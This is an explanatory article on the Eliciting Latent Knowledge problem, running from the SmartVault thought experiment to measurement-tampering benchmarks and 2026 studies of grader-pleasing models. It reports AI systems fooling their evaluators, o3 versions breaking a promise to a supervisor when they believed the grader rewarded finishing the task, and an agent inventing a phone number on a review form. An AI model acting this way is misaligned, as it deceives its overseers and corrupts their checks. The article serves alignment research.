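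In the thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief. The AI system contains a predictor, which uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos by whether the diamond looks safe, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

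Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop the thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The camera shows a diamond either way, so both get the same rating. If the goal were for the camera to show a diamond, both would be successes, just as any reward counts as success in a world that defines its own rewards. But the owner wants the diamond itself, so the rating is wrong for the sequence that let the thief take it.

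Extra cameras would make the owner harder to fool. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat them all. They would also rather not have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

### Two ways to answer a question

Their alternative is to use information the predictor already has. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a swap, its calculations must somehow take the swap into account. Developers could therefore train an addition to the predictor, called the reporter, to answer questions from those calculations, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report information it has about things people can't observe.

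The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is on the pedestal. The "human simulator" instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

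| What happened | Right answer | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief never got in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief took the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| The thief left a fake that people can spot | No | No | No | No |
| The thief left a fake that nobody can spot | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the top three cases can appear in the training data with reliable answers, and the reporters agree on all three. Both get the same score on these cases, so the scores don't favor the direct translator. If a case like the last one gets into the data, the person who labels it will write "yes", and the human simulator will score higher.

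The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* considers two worlds with identical camera pictures, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, because it uses only what a person could observe. The strategy therefore rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. However, a reporter's answers could depend on some hidden detail unrelated to the diamond, so giving different answers in the two worlds would not be enough to show that it was honest.

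### Asking the person who planned the deception

Christiano and colleagues develop their ideas as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it could fail. In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the SmartVault and try to fool observers. The operator knows what really happened, so they can supply correct answers for cases the observers get wrong.

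Suppose the camera system has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and loses marks, while the direct translator answers correctly.

The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter detects weakness 9 and anything else a human operator could have planned. It may miss a trick that is too subtle for the predictor to detect, but the direct translator would miss it too, so the two reporters again get the same marks. They differ only when the AI system relies on a physical effect that no human knows about. The careful person would not think to check for that, so the imitation reports that the diamond is safe.

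The builder can respond by using AI assistants to teach people more science. The breaker answers that training a neural network might discover facts much more efficiently than any scientific process could explain them to people. The SmartVault's AI system could then still have information that its overseers lacked.

These counterexamples show only that each method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems may break down soon after systems pass that level, with little warning. The standard leaves open how often ordinary training produces an honest reporter, which is partly an empirical question.

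### The 2023 measurement-tampering benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to study the problem experimentally. It introduced four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the detection methods don't get during training. The measurements always match the truth in "trusted" examples but sometimes don't in "untrusted" ones. A "fake positive" is an example where every measurement indicates success but the desired outcome did not happen.

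| Dataset | Question | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 8% |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
| Text properties | Does the text meet a certain condition? | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

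The diamond examples are short computer programs. A list represents the vault and starts with one diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then take turns changing things, and three measurements check for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three measurements are still positive.

Fake positives in the function dataset are simpler. One program is supposed to add two numbers but returns twice the first one. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and would fail on 1 + 2.

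A detection method scores each example by how likely its success is to be real. Roger and colleagues measured how often a random real success scored higher than a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They trained one method on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that someone interfered with some of them but not all. They then used it to check for similar signs inside the model when every measurement was positive.

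This method did best on the stories but was far from perfect. On function correctness, no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers, and simple methods did better than the more elaborate ones. On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple ones. The paper is inconsistent about how good these four were. According to its text, none came close to the detector trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, all four did.

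The results suggest that a model's internal calculations can sometimes reveal a false success, but they don't show how well this would work against a capable system. Roger and colleagues created the mismatches themselves instead of training an AI system to cause them. They also considered the diamond dataset their least realistic, so a method might succeed there by exploiting patterns that would not occur elsewhere.

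### When reading the true state helps

Unlike the SmartVault, the diamond dataset let the researchers look inside the vault. They defined the diamond as safe if the list still contained a diamond after the protector and the robber had finished. One line of code can check this, just as it can check for state 173 in the 256-state world. An evaluator with this kind of access doesn't need the camera, as long as the agent can't interfere with the check.

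The stories have no such state to read. A story about an AI system with a profit target has no bank account to check, so Roger and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the account would really contain the money and what an auditor would find. The "truth" in this dataset is therefore another model judgement, which could be wrong.

Even complete access helps only if someone can say which states count as success. Suppose a simulation of the SmartVault tracks every atom. A programmer could define success as a carbon crystal of a certain size on the pedestal. If the thief swapped the owner's diamond for another real one of the same size, the check would pass, even though the owner might want the original back. The definition would miss the intended goal, as faulty formal statements do in mathematics. The programmer could at least correct the definition, because people know what atoms and diamonds are.

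This becomes much harder when the simulation's basic parts are unfamiliar. Christiano and colleagues imagined aliens simulating our universe and giving us the code, a computer to run it on and software that turns it into video. We could read every detail but would still have to work out which parts corresponded to a person or a diamond. Christiano and colleagues thought this might take only a few years and that the right correspondence might seem obvious once found, but they had no general procedure for recognising it. In the worst case, the most accurate model of the world might contain nothing that resembles a diamond, just as the numbers in the 256-state world don't show whether its inhabitants are well off.

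### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on ELK within a year. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that one broad class of solutions can't be guaranteed to work.

They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which report what the agent considers most likely. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, for every other possible answer $\hat{y}$,

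$$\Pr(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr(Y = \hat{y} \mid o).$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, and the probabilities are the agent's own. Suppose an agent receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it was, "yes" is the honest answer even if the day was cloudy.

An evaluator who can't observe the sunshine can only reward answers that match their own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward will reproduce them. They call such an agent an "evaluation simulator", a broader version of the human simulator.

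More surprisingly, an agent can learn to predict its evaluator's judgments rather than the truth even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in a training set as working or faulty. An agent that learns to recognise faulty programs and one that learns to predict the engineer's labels will both get full marks, but they will later disagree about a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another could produce either.

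The theorem does not show that the evaluation simulator is the more likely result, and it does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining a model's internal calculations. It also assumes that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the problem of matching an alien simulation to human concepts.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to encourage honest answers by telling a small language model how easily its evaluator could be swayed. For each one-digit addition problem, the model was given a description of the evaluator and had to judge whether a user's answer was right. It always earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer, but the reward for accepting a wrong answer varied from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

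After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed, a description it had never seen. The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. However, the method worked in only six of nine training runs. The researchers also knew all the correct sums, so the experiment didn't test questions that nobody could check. A model asked to satisfy a perfect evaluator in the SmartVault might still imitate the most careful human it could imagine.

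### Models that side with their grader

Friedl and colleagues show that training could teach a model to follow its evaluator. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

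A model that acts to please its grader usually behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If the model's behaviour changed to match the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader.

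In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

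Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that the shift happened only because later versions had absorbed the documents better. However, the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks, and all of it comes from one training run.

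The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to how they trained that model. The method might instead be biased towards the grader, but a constant bias would not explain why the effect grew during o3's training.

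The study did not test whether models report hidden facts, so it isn't direct evidence that they become human simulators. But a model that optimizes for its grader's verdict has an incentive to give whatever answer the grader will accept. In the SmartVault, that answer is "yes" whenever the camera shows a diamond.

### Work that no program can grade

A similar gap between instrument readings and actual results occurs in ordinary work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that tests with short, easily graded answers are becoming obsolete, and that one way forward is to accept tasks whose results are hard to grade. It welcomes CRUX, a project that runs tests in settings where success "cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded".

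*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first test, in which an agent was asked to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The main criterion for success was publication. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, with one avoidable request for human help, and Apple approved it ten days later.

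By that criterion the agent succeeded, but the app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its picture in the store had visible formatting errors. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which the researchers discovered only by reading its logs. Apple's approval was a rough measure of the app's quality. The researchers learned more from the logs, but they warn that the logs of long tasks can be too large for anyone to be sure of finding every problem.

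For tasks like these, Epoch AI recommends borrowing the methods people already use to judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Other tests rely on a customer's point of view. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher counts a task as done only if they would want to use the product. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes a real café that an AI agent owns and runs, and a test in which people compare AI systems' work on real freelance projects with work by humans.

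Human judgement can be unreliable, even among experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used judges who knew the subject unusually well. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer each one, and asked the researchers who had written the unpublished papers to review the agents' papers. The agents handled the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both.

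The authors knew that an AI agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But AI reviewers that the agents consulted during the work had raised many of the same objections, so bias is a less likely explanation for the rejections. Stronger models have appeared since, so these two cases are more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to what agents can do now.

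The method works because the researchers had spent months on the same questions and could tell a sound answer from a plausible one. If an agent's paper relied on ideas that its reviewers could not follow, the reviewers, like the SmartVault's owner, could judge only whether the result looked right.
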